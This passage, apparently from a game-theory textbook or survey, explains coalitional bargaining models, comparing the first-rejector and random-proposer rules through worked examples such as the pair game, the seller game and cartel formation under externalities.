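With a = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.426 for a pair and 0.321 for all three players. Every player belongs to a pair, so all three have a threshold of 0.426. Whoever proposes first names one partner, gives her 0.426 and keeps 0.474. As δ approaches 1, both shares approach 0.45. The third player gets nothing, and the players miss out on the extra 0.1 that all three could have earned together.

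A proposer who included all three players would have to give each of the other two 0.426 and would keep only 0.147. The third player would rather join for 0.05 than get nothing, but he can't commit to accepting so little, because once the others have made him an offer, he can refuse it and make the next one himself.

Patience makes this problem worse, because it raises the price of every additional partner. All three players sign if

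a ≤ (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ).

The limit is 0.75 when δ = 0.5 and falls towards 2/3 as δ approaches 1. *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (Kawamori, 2006) shows that, for a given δ below 1, full cooperation is harder to achieve under the first-rejector rule than when a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to propose. With the lottery, all three players sign for any a up to 0.833 when δ = 0.5. The difference between the two rules disappears as δ approaches 1.

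### The seller game

In the seller game, the seller and one buyer together earn as much as all three players. Either buyer can form such a pair with the seller, so everyone has a threshold of δ/(1 + δ), or 0.474 with δ = 0.9. If the seller proposes first, she picks a buyer, pays him 0.474 and keeps 0.526. If a buyer proposes first, he gets 0.526 and the seller gets 0.474. If the players are patient, the seller and one buyer each get about half.

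These are the payoffs the seller and a single buyer would get in Rubinstein's game, so the second buyer has no effect on the price. In the core, by contrast, his presence raises the price to 1.

To see why, suppose the seller offers buyer 2 only 0.1 and plans to approach buyer 3 if he refuses. Buyer 2 refuses, which gives him the right to make the next offer, and he offers her 0.474. If she turned this down and went to buyer 3, he would have the same right, so he wouldn't accept less than 0.474 either. She would get 0.526 a round later, which is worth 0.474 today, so she gains nothing by switching.

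Buyer 3 would let the seller have 0.9, but he can't make an offer while the other two are negotiating. The right to counter-propose protects the chosen buyer from his rival's competition, and he loses this protection if a lottery picks the next proposer. The prediction is more realistic when the seller has promised one buyer exclusive talks than in an auction, where a rival can interrupt.

### Who speaks first

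A proposer never wants a partner with a lower threshold than his own, so the grand coalition can form only if no player has a lower threshold than the first proposer. The order of proposers can therefore determine whether the outcome is efficient. In an example from Ray, players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, all three players earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing. With δ = 0.9, players 1 and 2 each have a threshold of 1.42, and player 3 has a threshold of 1.04.

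| First proposer | Who signs | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Players 1 and 2 | 1.58, 1.42, 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 | Players 1 and 2 | 1.42, 1.58, 0 | 3 |
| Player 3 | All three | 1.42, 1.42, 1.16 | 4 |

When player 3 proposes, he needs both of the others, so he pays them their thresholds and keeps the rest. Players 1 and 2 leave him out of their own proposals because he would add 1 to what they earn but wouldn't accept less than 1.04. With δ = 0.99, his threshold is only 1.005, so the proposer gains just 0.005 by excluding him, but the three players together still lose 1.

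The same thing happens in the seller game if buyer 3 values the object at only 0.8. With δ = 0.9, the seller's threshold is still 0.474. If buyer 3 makes the first offer, he buys the object at that price and gains 0.326, although buyer 2 values it more. Buyer 3 might then resell it to buyer 2, but in the model the first agreement is final.

### Offers made to be refused

The threshold equations fail when a player prefers to wait. In Ray's four-player example, player 1 can earn 50 with any one of the others, any two of players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 100 together, and all other coalitions earn nothing.

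Suppose everyone made acceptable offers. With δ = 0.9, players 2, 3 and 4 would each have a threshold of 47.4, because they can divide 100 with each other. If player 1 proposed first, he would have to give one of them 47.4 out of 50 and would keep only 2.6.

Player 1 does better by offering player 2 nothing. She refuses and, a round later, forms a pair with player 3 or player 4. Player 1 and the remaining player then have only each other as possible partners. They divide 50 as in Rubinstein's game, and player 1 gets at least 23.7. Discounted to the start, this is worth 21.3, about eight times what he could get by making an acceptable offer.

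Ray advises against taking the delay itself too seriously. It arises partly because player 1 has to propose a coalition that includes himself. If he could pass the turn to another player, he wouldn't need to make an offer he expects that player to refuse. But he would still want two of the others to leave before he negotiated, and the threshold equations would still give the wrong answer for him. Ray and Vohra add that such an offer is useful only if a refusal affects who proposes next.

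A condition on the thresholds rules out such delay. We solve the equations for each possible group of remaining players and check that each player's threshold in a group is at least δ times his threshold in every smaller group inside it. If this holds, nobody gains by waiting for others to leave, and every stationary equilibrium satisfies the equations. Player 1's thresholds violate the condition because his threshold is 2.4 when all four players are present and 23.7 when only two remain. Games in which a coalition's worth depends only on its size, such as the pair game, always satisfy the condition.

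### When everyone signs at once

The core reappears if the grand coalition forms without delay and the players are very patient. Suppose player 1 proposes a division to everyone and they all accept. The others get their thresholds, and player 1 gets m₁/δ. Now take any coalition S and any member i. Since i could propose S when it was his turn,

mᵢ/δ + the sum of mⱼ over the other members j of S ≥ v(S).

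As δ approaches 1, the difference between mᵢ and mᵢ/δ disappears, and each player's threshold approaches his share of the agreement. In the limit, the members of S therefore together get at least v(S). This holds for every coalition, so the division is in the core. The argument still works if some players would make unacceptable offers, because a player's threshold can't be lower than the value the equation gives.

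So if the core is empty, sufficiently patient players never all sign at once, whoever proposes first. Coase's argument therefore fails in the pair game with a = 0.9, at least under this protocol. The players know all the worths and can make binding agreements, but they still waste 0.1.

The division in the seller game, about (½, ½, 0), is outside the core even though the players waste nothing. This doesn't contradict the result, because the grand coalition doesn't form. Buyer 3 has a threshold of about ½ but gets 0, because nobody has to make him an offer. He and the seller could both gain from a sale at 0.6, but she has already signed with buyer 2.

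A nonempty core doesn't guarantee that everyone will sign, either. Ray considers an employer who produces 1 with one worker and somewhat more with two. If the employer produces 1.4 with two workers, the core contains the division that gives the employer everything. But when the players are patient, a second worker would add 0.4 and cost about 0.5, so the employer hires only one. For the same reason, neither worker proposes a deal for all three. If the employer produced 1.6 with two workers, all three players would sign, and each would get about 0.53. In general, whether everyone signs regardless of who proposes first depends on how the full group's average worth per player compares with that of smaller groups.

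### Convex games and equal shares

The result is more favourable in strictly convex games, where the convexity inequality is strict whenever neither coalition contains the other. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, if the players are patient enough, such games have an efficient stationary equilibrium for at least one choice of first proposer. This holds when the first proposer is a player with the lowest threshold, because everyone else is then an acceptable partner for him.

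Other first proposers may still cause a loss, even with only two players. Suppose player 1 can earn 0.6 alone, player 2 can earn nothing alone, and together they can earn 1. With δ = 0.9, player 1's threshold is 0.54. If player 2 proposes first, she offers him that amount and keeps 0.46. If player 1 proposes first, he would have to offer her 0.414, leaving him 0.586. He takes the 0.6 he can earn alone instead, so the two earn 0.4 less in total than they could together.

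When the right player makes the first offer, the division approaches the egalitarian allocation that Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray defined in 1989. They counted one division as more equal than another with the same total if the poorest player gets at least as much, the two poorest together get at least as much, and so on, and at least one of these amounts is larger. In a convex game, the egalitarian allocation is the one core division that is more equal than all the others.

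Ray's example with worths of 3 and 4 is convex but not strictly convex, yet it has the same limit. If player 3 starts, the shares approach 1.5, 1.5 and 1. An equal split would give each player 4/3, but players 1 and 2 would then get less together than the 3 they can earn without player 3. The most equal division in the core therefore gives them 1.5 each.

For the three towns that could share a water plant, the core allows an equal split. The average saving per town is higher when all three share the plant than when any two do, so whichever town proposes first proposes a plant shared by all three. If the towns are patient, each saves about $6.7 million. The nucleolus gives town 1 a larger share because it depends on what each pair could save, even when that saving is too small to make the pair worth forming.

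The players' shares in this model are similar because anyone who receives an offer has the same right to refuse it and make the next one, not because any player cares about equality. Ray therefore warns that roughly equal division doesn't carry over to every other protocol, whereas some inefficiency does.

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* by Vohra and Ray (2025) relates the result for convex games to Nash's approach of deriving a solution from general properties. If never agreeing is worth 0 to everyone, the limit is the core division with the largest product of payoffs. The amount a coalition could earn elsewhere only sets a minimum for its members' total payoff and is not subtracted before the rest is divided.

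Vohra and Ray's own solution differs from the bargaining game when the core is empty. They let a coalition threaten only with the division it would choose under the same principle. In the pair game with a = 0.9, a pair would choose 0.45 each, so it has no credible threat against a division in which one of its members already gets that much. Their solution therefore has all three players sign, with two getting 0.45 each and the third getting 0.1. This wastes nothing, but under the first-rejector rule the third player would refuse 0.1 and make his own offer.

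## When the next proposer is drawn by lot

Under the first-rejector rule, a player who refuses an offer always makes the next one. In *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, Okada (1996) instead chose the proposer at random in every round. A player who refuses may still propose next, but someone else may be chosen and leave him out of the coalition. In the seller game, this change raises the price from about 1/2 to nearly 1 when the players are patient.

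### Recognition probabilities and expected payoffs

At the start of each round, player i becomes the proposer with recognition probability pᵢ. If anyone refuses the offer, the next round begins with a new lottery.

Let wᵢ be the payoff that player i expects before the lottery. With stationary strategies, a refusal brings the players back to the same situation one round later, so player i's acceptance threshold is mᵢ = δwᵢ. As under the first-rejector rule, a proposer chooses the coalition that leaves him the most after he gives his partners their thresholds. Let Rᵢ be the amount that player i keeps when he proposes.

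If outsiders earn nothing once a coalition has formed, as in both running examples, then

wᵢ = pᵢRᵢ + qᵢmᵢ,

where qᵢ is the probability that someone else proposes and includes player i. Otherwise he gets nothing. In games where outsiders can still earn something, the equation has a further term for what he expects from bargaining among them.

Under the first-rejector rule, a player's threshold is δ times Rᵢ, his payoff as a proposer. Under the lottery, it is δ times an average of Rᵢ and less favourable outcomes, so refusing is worth less.

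If every proposer includes everyone, the equations reduce to wᵢ = pᵢv(N), so a player who proposes half the time expects half the total. When players differ in patience, each player's share is proportional to pᵢ/(1 − δᵢ). A player whose discount factor is 0.95 expects as much as one whose discount factor is 0.9 but who is twice as likely to propose.

For patient players, such an agreement lasts only if the shares pᵢv(N) are in the core. In the pair game with a = 0.6, no core division gives anyone more than 0.4. If player 1 had a recognition probability of ½, he would expect 0.5, so the other two would do better as a pair.

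Few real negotiations begin with a lottery, but Okada suggests that the random draw can represent chance events, such as which workers meet an employer, or a player's own estimate of the risk of missing out.

### Why nobody waits

In Ray's four-player example, one player made an offer that he expected the other side to refuse. Okada proved that this can't happen under the lottery if the game is superadditive. The players' expected payoffs can't add up to more than v(N), so their thresholds add up to at most δv(N). A proposer can therefore offer everyone else slightly more than their thresholds and still keep more than his own, which is all he would get if someone refused his offer.

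To make Ray's example superadditive, suppose that all four players earn 150 together, which is what two separate pairs could earn, and any three earn 100. With δ = 0.9 and the first-rejector rule, players 2, 3 and 4 each have a threshold of 47.4. Player 1 would keep only about 8 if he signed all of them, so he still prefers to wait for two of them to leave. Under the lottery, the four thresholds total at most 135, so player 1 can sign everyone and get at least 15 more than he would by waiting.

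*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2022) extends the result to games in which coalitions affect one another's worth. Players still agree at once if every coalition has a positive worth and no merger of two or more coalitions lowers their combined worth.

### The pair game

Suppose all three players have equal chances to propose and a = 0.9. If every proposer chooses a pair, the players earn 0.9 in total and each expects 0.3. When they are patient, 0.3 is also the least a responder will accept, so the proposer gives one partner 0.3 and keeps 0.6. The proposer leaves out the third player because including them would add only 0.1 to the total but require giving them 0.3. With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.63 and the partner gets 0.27.

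The partner accepts 0.3, half of what the proposer keeps, because refusing is risky. In the next round she would be equally likely to propose and keep 0.6, become a partner and get 0.3, or get nothing, which averages 0.3. Under the first-rejector rule she would be sure to propose next, so she wouldn't accept so little. Patience doesn't remove the proposer's advantage, because a patient partner still risks being left out of the next pair.

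All three players would be better off with 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 than with 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Okada explains in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* why player 1 doesn't propose this division. Player 3 would refuse 0.04, since he can expect 0.3 from the next round. Player 1 would then lose his turn and could expect only 0.3.

With a = 0.7, neither a pair nor the three-player coalition can form every time. If all three always signed, each would have a threshold of about 1/3, which is more than the 0.3 that a third member adds, so proposers would leave someone out. If pairs always formed, each player would expect only 0.233, which is less than 0.3, so proposers would include everyone.

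The equilibrium is therefore a mixture, in which proposers sometimes choose a pair and sometimes all three. They are willing to do both only if the threshold is 0.3, which leaves the proposer with 0.4 in either case. Expected payoffs then add up to 0.9. Since all three together earn 1 and a pair earns 0.7, a pair must form one-third of the time.

For patient players, the probability of a pair is 1/(1 − a) − 3, which rises from 0 at a = 2/3 to 1 at a = 3/4. With δ = 0.9, proposers mix when a is between 0.7 and about 0.77.

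### The seller game

Suppose all three players have equal chances to propose, and the seller picks either buyer with probability ½ when she proposes. Writing w₁ for the seller's expected payoff and w₂ for each buyer's, we have

w₁ = ⅓(1 − δw₂) + ⅔δw₁

w₂ = ⅓(1 − δw₁) + ⅙δw₂.

Okada solves the same equations for an employer who needs one of two workers:

w₁ = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ) and w₂ = (2 − 2δ)/(6 − 5δ).

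With δ = 0.9, the seller expects 11/15 and each buyer 2/15. If the seller proposes, she sells at 0.88 and leaves the buyer 0.12. If a buyer proposes, he pays her 0.66 and keeps 0.34.

A buyer accepts 0.12 because, if he refuses, there is a 1/2 chance that the seller trades with the other buyer next. He has a 1/3 chance of making the next proposal himself and a 1/6 chance of receiving another offer from the seller. Under the first-rejector rule, a buyer who refused would be certain to make the next offer, so he would accept no less than 0.474.

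The table gives the seller's expected payoff under both rules if each player is equally likely to make the first proposal.

| Discount factor | Random-proposer rule | First-rejector rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.491 |
| 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.499 |

Rearranging the seller's equation shows why her payoff approaches 1:

(1 − δ)w₁ = p₁(1 − δw₁ − δw₂).

The left side is what she loses by waiting a round. She loses only the discount, because she belongs to every coalition that can earn anything and so can't be left out of an agreement. As δ approaches 1, this loss approaches 0, so w₁ + w₂ must approach 1. The expected payoffs of all three players add up to 1, so the other buyer's payoff must approach 0. The two buyers have the same expected payoff, so both approach 0.

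The argument works for any positive p₁, but the seller's expected payoff may be far from its limit unless δ is very close to 1. If she proposes only one time in ten, she expects about 0.38 with δ = 0.9 and 0.85 with δ = 0.99.

If buyer 3 values the object at only 0.8, the price approaches 0.8 as the players become more patient. At a lower price, buyer 3 could make a profit whenever he proposed, which contradicts the argument above that he gets almost nothing. At a higher price, he could not compete, so the seller and buyer 2 would bargain as equals and settle near ½, which contradicts a price above 0.8. The core allows any price from 0.8 to 1, so drawing the proposer by lot leads to the lowest price in the core.

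### Comparing the two rules

In *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, Okada (2012) extends the argument about the seller to other three-player games in which all three players together earn more than any pair. If some player belongs to every coalition that forms in equilibrium, the probability that all three sign an agreement approaches 1 as δ approaches 1.

This changes the result for Ray's employer, who produces 1 with one worker and 1.4 with two. If the players are patient, the employer hires only one worker under the first-rejector rule. Under the lottery, the threat of replacement lowers each wage to about 0.4, and the employer nearly always hires both. With δ = 0.9, the chance that one worker remains unemployed is less than 3 per cent.

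The table compares the two rules for patient players with equal chances to propose.

| Game | First-rejector rule | Random-proposer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pair game, a = 0.9 | A pair, 0.45 each | A pair, 0.6 for the proposer and 0.3 for the partner |
| Pair game, a = 0.7 | A pair, 0.35 each | All three two times in three, otherwise a pair; 0.4 for the proposer and 0.3 for each partner |
| Seller game | Seller and one buyer, ½ each | Seller and one buyer, nearly 1 for the seller |
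| Employer and two workers | Employer and one worker, ½ each | Nearly always all three, 0.6 for the employer and 0.4 for each worker |

Kawamori studies both rules within one model, in which the chance of proposing next can depend on who has just refused. If a player who refuses proposes next with probability μ, all three players sign in the pair game exactly when

a ≤ (1 − δ + 2δμ)/(1 − δ + 3δμ).

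The first-rejector rule corresponds to μ = 1 and the lottery to μ = 1/3. A higher μ lowers the limit on a. The two limits converge as δ approaches 1, but they appear only when all three players are certain to sign. The rules still differ when a is above both limits, as the table shows for a = 0.7.

Kawamori concludes that a bargaining procedure should make players who refuse an offer less likely to propose next. That makes full agreement easier, but weakens responders and lets the proposer keep more.

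Montero finds the same conflict between efficiency and equality in a game where any three of five players can earn 14, any four can earn 18, and other coalitions earn nothing. Under the first-rejector rule, patient players form a group of three, which has the highest worth per member. Under the lottery, each responder accepts 3.6, so the proposer gains by including a fourth member, who adds 4. The four players earn 18, but the proposer keeps 7.2, twice as much as each partner.

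Montero proves that the lottery is at least as efficient as the first-rejector rule whenever players are interchangeable and equally likely to propose, and only one coalition can earn anything. The ranking can reverse if the players left behind can also earn something. Suppose groups of two, three, four and five earn 5, 14, 18 and 19. Under the first-rejector rule, three players leave together and the other two then form a pair, for a total of 19. Under the lottery, four players leave together, and the total is 18.

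### Several predictions for one game

A player's expected payoff under the lottery depends on how often others include him, which depends on how much they must offer him to get his agreement. These effects can reinforce each other and produce several equilibria.

In another of Montero's five-player games, groups of two, three, four and five earn 4, 9, 11.5 and 13. If everyone expects a group of three to form and then a pair, the total is 13 and each player expects 2.6. A fourth member would add 2.5 to the group of three, but the proposer would have to give that member about 2.6, so proposers stop at three. If everyone expects a group of four, each player expects only 2.3, which is less than the 2.5 a fourth member adds, so proposers include one. Both outcomes are equilibria when players are patient. If bargaining ended as soon as one coalition formed, each player would expect only 1.8 from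 groups of three, and proposers would want a fourth member.

Evdokimov shows that several predictions are possible even when bargaining ends with the first coalition and outsiders get nothing. In his model, a proposer may also pass and wait for the next lottery. He gives two three-player examples, each with exactly three sets of equilibrium payoffs.

In one example, the players have equal chances to propose and δ = 0.9. Players 2 and 3 earn 1 together. Any coalition that includes player 1 and at least one other earns 0.4, and nobody earns anything alone. Players 2 and 3 always propose to each other, so the outcome depends on what player 1 does.

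- If player 1 always passes, players 2 and 3 have thresholds of 0.429. Either would cost him more than the 0.4 they could earn together, so he does best to pass.
- If he always forms a pair, he picks players 2 and 3 equally often, and their thresholds fall to 0.353. He keeps 0.047, so he does best to make an offer.
- If he passes two times in three, their thresholds are exactly 0.4 and he doesn't mind which he does.

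When player 1 passes, players 2 and 3 both remain in the game, but when he forms a pair, one of them gets nothing. Passing therefore raises their thresholds, which gives him a reason to pass. Adding player 1 to the other two lowers their worth, so the game isn't superadditive and Okada's proof that nobody waits doesn't apply.

Evdokimov's other example has several equilibria without any waiting. Player 1 earns 1 alone, and players 2 and 3 each earn 2 alone. Any pair earns 2.5, and all three together earn 5. Player 1 proposes with probability 15/16 but is impatient, with a discount factor of 16/23. Players 2 and 3 each propose with probability 1/32 and have a discount factor of 64/65.

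Player 1 always proposes an agreement among all three. When player 2 proposes, she can take a payoff of 2 alone or include both other players, which adds 3 to the amount to be shared. She includes them if their thresholds add up to less than 3. Player 3 faces the same choice.

| What players 2 and 3 propose | Thresholds of players 1, 2 and 3 | Cost to player 2 of including both others |
|---|---|---|
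| Always to act alone | 2.22, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.02 |
| Each option half the time | 2, 1, 1 | 3 |
| Always all three | 1.5, 1.4, 1.4 | 2.9 |

If players 2 and 3 act alone, each has one chance in 32 per round of losing everything because the other proposes. This small risk has a large effect because they are very patient. When they include everyone, the risk disappears and each one's threshold rises by 0.6. Player 1 then has to give them 1.2 more in total when he proposes, and his own threshold falls by about 0.72. Player 2 saves more on player 1 than the extra he must give player 3, so including both becomes worthwhile.

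Evdokimov shows that every game sufficiently close to this one also has at least three equilibrium payoffs, so the result doesn't depend on these exact numbers. He also cites an earlier example by Huibin Yan in which 150 players have equal recognition probabilities and a common discount factor, so multiple equilibria don't require players to differ in either.

### When the prediction is unique

Evdokimov proves that stationary expected payoffs are unique if two conditions hold. Every proposer must strictly prefer making an acceptable offer to passing in every equilibrium, and the characteristic function must be M♮-concave (read "M-natural-concave"). This means that, for any two coalitions C and D that can form and any player i in C but not in D, at least one of two changes is possible without lowering the coalitions' combined worth:

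- Player i moves from C to D.
- Player i changes places with someone who is in D but not in C.

Both coalitions must still be able to form after the change. The recognition probabilities and discount factors can be different for every player.

M♮-concavity is equivalent to a condition called gross substitutes, which is easier to understand if we treat thresholds as the prices of partners. When one partner's price rises, a proposer may replace that partner, but she has no reason to drop another whose price is unchanged. Gross substitutes fails in the example with singles worth 1, 2 and 2. Player 2 wants both of the others or neither, so a higher price for player 1 can make her drop player 3 as well. The example also fails the formal test for M♮-concavity, because the grand coalition and player 1 alone are together worth 6, but moving player 2 to join player 1 leaves two pairs worth 5 in total.

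Evdokimov's examples show that neither condition is enough by itself. The game in which player 1 may pass is M♮-concave but has equilibria with delay, while the other has no delay but isn't M♮-concave. Raising 0.4 to anything above 3/7 in the game with passing restores uniqueness. The thresholds of players 2 and 3 can't add up to more than 6/7, so at least one threshold is then low enough for player 1 to make an offer.

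Delay is also impossible if adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth or prevents it from forming. Both running examples meet this condition when we allow only coalitions with a positive worth, and both are M♮-concave. The payoffs calculated above are therefore the only stationary ones. The conditions also cover some joint ventures with rising coordination costs, and governments whose worth depends on assigning parties to the posts that suit them best.

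The proof relies on counting equilibria. In a game where one number describes everyone's payoffs, we could plot the payoff that results from the players' best choices against the payoff they expect. An equilibrium would be a point where this curve crosses the diagonal. A curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it has one more downward crossing than upward crossings, so if every crossing is downward, there is only one equilibrium.

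With several players, a number called the fixed-point index replaces the direction of the crossing. Evdokimov shows that an equilibrium has index +1 if each proposer has a single best choice. A game with several equilibrium payoffs must therefore have an equilibrium in which some proposer is indifferent, as in the middle case of both examples. Under M♮-concavity, the ties between a proposer's best coalitions all come from adding, dropping or replacing one player at a time. Evdokimov uses this to prove that equilibria with ties also have index +1, as long as nobody wants to pass.

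M♮-concavity isn't necessary for uniqueness. Yan proved uniqueness for games in which worth depends only on a coalition's size and never falls as the coalition grows, provided players have equal chances to propose and a common discount factor. Under the same assumptions, she also obtained a result for convex games, where partners make one another more valuable instead of acting as substitutes. This result covers equilibria in which no proposer could enlarge her coalition without lowering her own payoff.

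### Productivity and patience

When the prediction is unique, we can ask how a change in one player's circumstances affects her payoff without choosing among equilibria. If a player becomes more productive and adds the same extra amount to every coalition she joins, then under Evdokimov's conditions her threshold rises, but by no more than that amount.

If a player becomes more patient, her threshold rises or stays the same. But her threshold is her discount factor times her expected payoff, so her expected payoff can fall. In Evdokimov's example, two players can earn 3 each alone or 4 together, bargaining ends with the first coalition, and they are equally likely to propose. Both start with a discount factor of ½. As player 1's rises from ½ to 2/3, both thresholds stay at 1, but player 1's expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. It falls because player 2, who is indifferent between including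 player 1 and acting alone, acts alone more often in equilibrium as player 1 becomes more patient.

In Rubinstein's two-player game, greater patience always brings a larger share, because neither player can reach an agreement without the other. Under the lottery, a more patient player can hold out for more, but proposers may respond by leaving her out more often. Evdokimov cites Kawamori's result that, in majority bargaining among nearly identical players, the second effect outweighs the first unless everyone must agree.

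## Why the coalition that forms may be too small

According to the argument associated with Ronald Coase, players who know every coalition's worth and can sign binding contracts will reach an efficient agreement. Ray points out that with transferable utility, the players would then always choose the arrangement with the highest total, and the protocol would affect only how they share it. The pair game with a = 0.9 is a counterexample under both the first-rejector rule and the random-proposer rule, because the proposer would have to give the third player more than that player adds to the total.

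### The average-worth test

Ray and Vohra prove that this problem affects a wide class of games. They assume stationary strategies and a protocol in which the first player to refuse makes the next offer with some positive probability μ, while the others have equal chances if he doesn't. If patient players form the grand coalition at once, whoever proposes first, then no smaller coalition has a higher average worth. With n players in total and s members in coalition S, this means

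v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S.

For the proof, suppose that everyone proposes the grand coalition. Smaller coalitions then never form, so what a player could earn in one doesn't affect what he gets by refusing. All players therefore have the same acceptance threshold, just as they would if smaller coalitions were worthless:

m = δμv(N)/((1 − δ) + δμn).

A proposer who includes everyone keeps v(N) − (n − 1)m. If he proposes a smaller coalition S, he keeps v(S) − (s − 1)m. He is willing to include everyone only if

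v(N) − v(S) ≥ (n − s)m.

The left side is what the extra members add and the right side is what they cost. Substituting for m and rearranging gives

v(N)/((1 − δ) + δμn) ≥ v(S)/((1 − δ) + δμs).

As δ approaches 1, the terms in 1 − δ disappear and δμ cancels, which leaves the two averages.

Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the converse holds under the first-rejector rule, and Okada showed that it holds under a lottery with equal chances. Under either rule, if no smaller coalition has a higher average worth, patient players have an equilibrium in which they all sign at once. Ray and Vohra leave the converse open for other values of μ.

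An equal split gives the members of S a total of s × v(N)/n, so a game passes the test exactly when the equal split is in the core. This is stricter than requiring a nonempty core. The three towns pass because they save more on average together than in any pair. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, also use the earlier game in which players 1 and 2 earn 3 together and all three earn 4. Its core contains (1.5, 1.5, 1), but it fails the test because the pair's average is 1.5 and the grand coalition's is only 1.33. Under the first-rejector rule, patient players 1 and 2 leave out player 3 when they propose, so the three players earn 3 in total instead of 4.

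The test doesn't measure how much the players lose when a game fails it. In the same game, if each player is equally likely to propose in every round and δ = 0.9, players 1 and 2 leave out player 3 only about 3 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.03. Impatience can also help, because impatient players will join for a smaller share. Under the first-rejector rule, all three sign whenever δ is 0.5 or less.

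### How much the proposer must share

Ray and Vohra isolate the effect of sharing by removing the bargaining from the pair game. A lottery picks a ringleader, who can form any coalition. She must divide a fraction k of its worth equally among the members, including herself, and she keeps the rest.

With both of the others, she gets 1 − k + k/3, or 1 − 2k/3. With one partner, she gets a(1 − k/2). She chooses all three only if

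k ≤ 6(1 − a)/(4 − 3a).

At a = 0.9, the limit on k is about 0.46. If k = 0.4, the proposer gets 0.733 with everyone and 0.72 with one partner, so she includes everyone. If k = 0.5, she gets 0.667 with everyone and 0.675 with one partner, so she chooses one partner. If k = 1, she chooses the coalition with the highest average worth, which is a pair, at 0.45 per member compared with 0.333 in the full group.

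A ringleader who keeps nearly everything makes the efficient choice because she receives nearly all of any increase in the total. This leaves little for the other two, who each get only 0.133 at k = 0.4. In the bargaining games, k depends on how much a responder can expect to get by refusing. When patient players form a pair, the partner gets half of the pair's worth under the first-rejector rule (k = 1) and a third under the lottery (k = 2/3). Both values of k are well above 0.46.

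### When outsiders affect a coalition's worth

Even a ringleader who keeps everything can make an inefficient choice if her coalition's worth depends on what the outsiders do. A coalition structure π is a division of all the players into separate coalitions. A partition function describes this dependence by assigning a worth v(S, π) to each coalition S in each coalition structure π that contains it. If each coalition's worth is the same in every structure that contains it, the partition function reduces to a characteristic function.

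Ray and Vohra derive these worths by treating each coalition as a single player and taking the Nash equilibrium of the game between them. When firms choose output, for example, each of q sellers earns D/(q + 1)², as before, whether that seller is one firm or a cartel of ten. Since a coalition's members don't yet know what the outsiders will do, a proposal must now include a division for every coalition structure that could still arise.

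Superadditivity no longer guarantees that the grand coalition earns the most. In an example from Montero, three players earn 3 each if they stay separate. If two merge, they earn 7 together and the outsider earns 0. If all three merge, they earn 8 together. Any two coalitions gain by merging, but the total is highest, at 9, when nobody merges.

Ray and Vohra show how externalities can mislead a ringleader with a six-player example, in which all structures other than these three earn nothing.

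| Sizes of the coalitions | Their worths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 5, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |

The ringleader of each coalition keeps the coalition's whole worth, so k = 0. If the first ringleader forms a group of three, the next one prefers a pair, which earns 5, to another group of three, which earns 4. That would leave the first ringleader with only 2, so she does better to form a pair. The next ringleader then also forms a pair, and each ringleader gets 3. The players end up with the lowest total in the table, even though neither ringleader had to share anything.

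### Predicting the sizes of coalitions

When players are interchangeable, Ray and Vohra can predict coalition sizes with an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the talks.

1. If one player remains, he stands alone.
2. If more players remain, consider each size of coalition they could form next. We already know what the players left after that would do, so we can predict the complete coalition structure and calculate the new coalition's average worth in it.
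3. Choose the size with the highest predicted average worth, and the largest such size if there is a tie.
4. Continue back to the point where everyone is present, then follow the choices forward.

Suppose three players can provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. If all three cooperate, each gets 12. If only two cooperate, they get 7 each and the third player gets 16. If all three act separately, each gets 6.

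After one player leaves alone, the other two stay together, because 7 is more than 6. The choices at the start are therefore as follows.

| Size of the first coalition | What the others do | Average worth of the first coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay together | 16 |
| 2 | The last player stands alone | 7 |
| 3 | Nobody is left | 12 |

The first player leaves and lets the other two provide the good. The total is 30 instead of 36.

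The algorithm uses average worth because the first-rejector rule lets a responder refuse an offer and then make the same offer himself. Patient members of a coalition therefore share its worth almost equally, and the proposer looks for the largest equal share. Ray and Vohra prove that if players are patient enough, every stationary equilibrium without delay produces the coalition sizes given by the algorithm.

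Such an equilibrium exists if the average worth never rises from one coalition to the next. This always holds for a characteristic function, because a later coalition with a higher average would have formed earlier. With externalities, the average can rise, and players may then prefer to wait. In one of Ray and Vohra's five-player games, the algorithm predicts a group of four, whose members get 1.5 each, and a single player who gets 2. In another equilibrium, three players form a group and get about 1 each, while the other two make offers they expect to be refused. After the three leave, the remaining two form a pair and get about 4 each.

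When average worth doesn't rise, the predicted sizes are also an equilibrium outcome under other protocols if a player who refuses has a better than even chance of proposing next. The prediction therefore depends less on the first-rejector rule, though Ray and Vohra don't prove that it is the only outcome under these other protocols.

For interchangeable firms that choose output, the algorithm predicts an industry-wide cartel only if there are at most four firms. With ten firms, one stays out and the other nine form a cartel. The outsider earns D/9 and each member earns D/81. No member wants to leave too, because the cartel would then collapse and each of the ten firms would earn D/121. The outcome is inefficient only for the firms, which together earn 2D/9 instead of the D/4 they would earn as a single cartel. Their customers, who are not players in this game, would prefer more competition.

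In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996), Bloch analyses cartels with a simpler model. He fixes how each coalition will divide its worth, so players propose only coalitions. When players are interchangeable, he can replace the bargaining with a short game in which players take turns choosing the size of the next coalition. The two games give the same sizes if coalitions that form earlier give their members higher payoffs. Ray and Vohra obtain nearly the same cartel sizes, but they derive the equal shares that Bloch assumes from bargaining.

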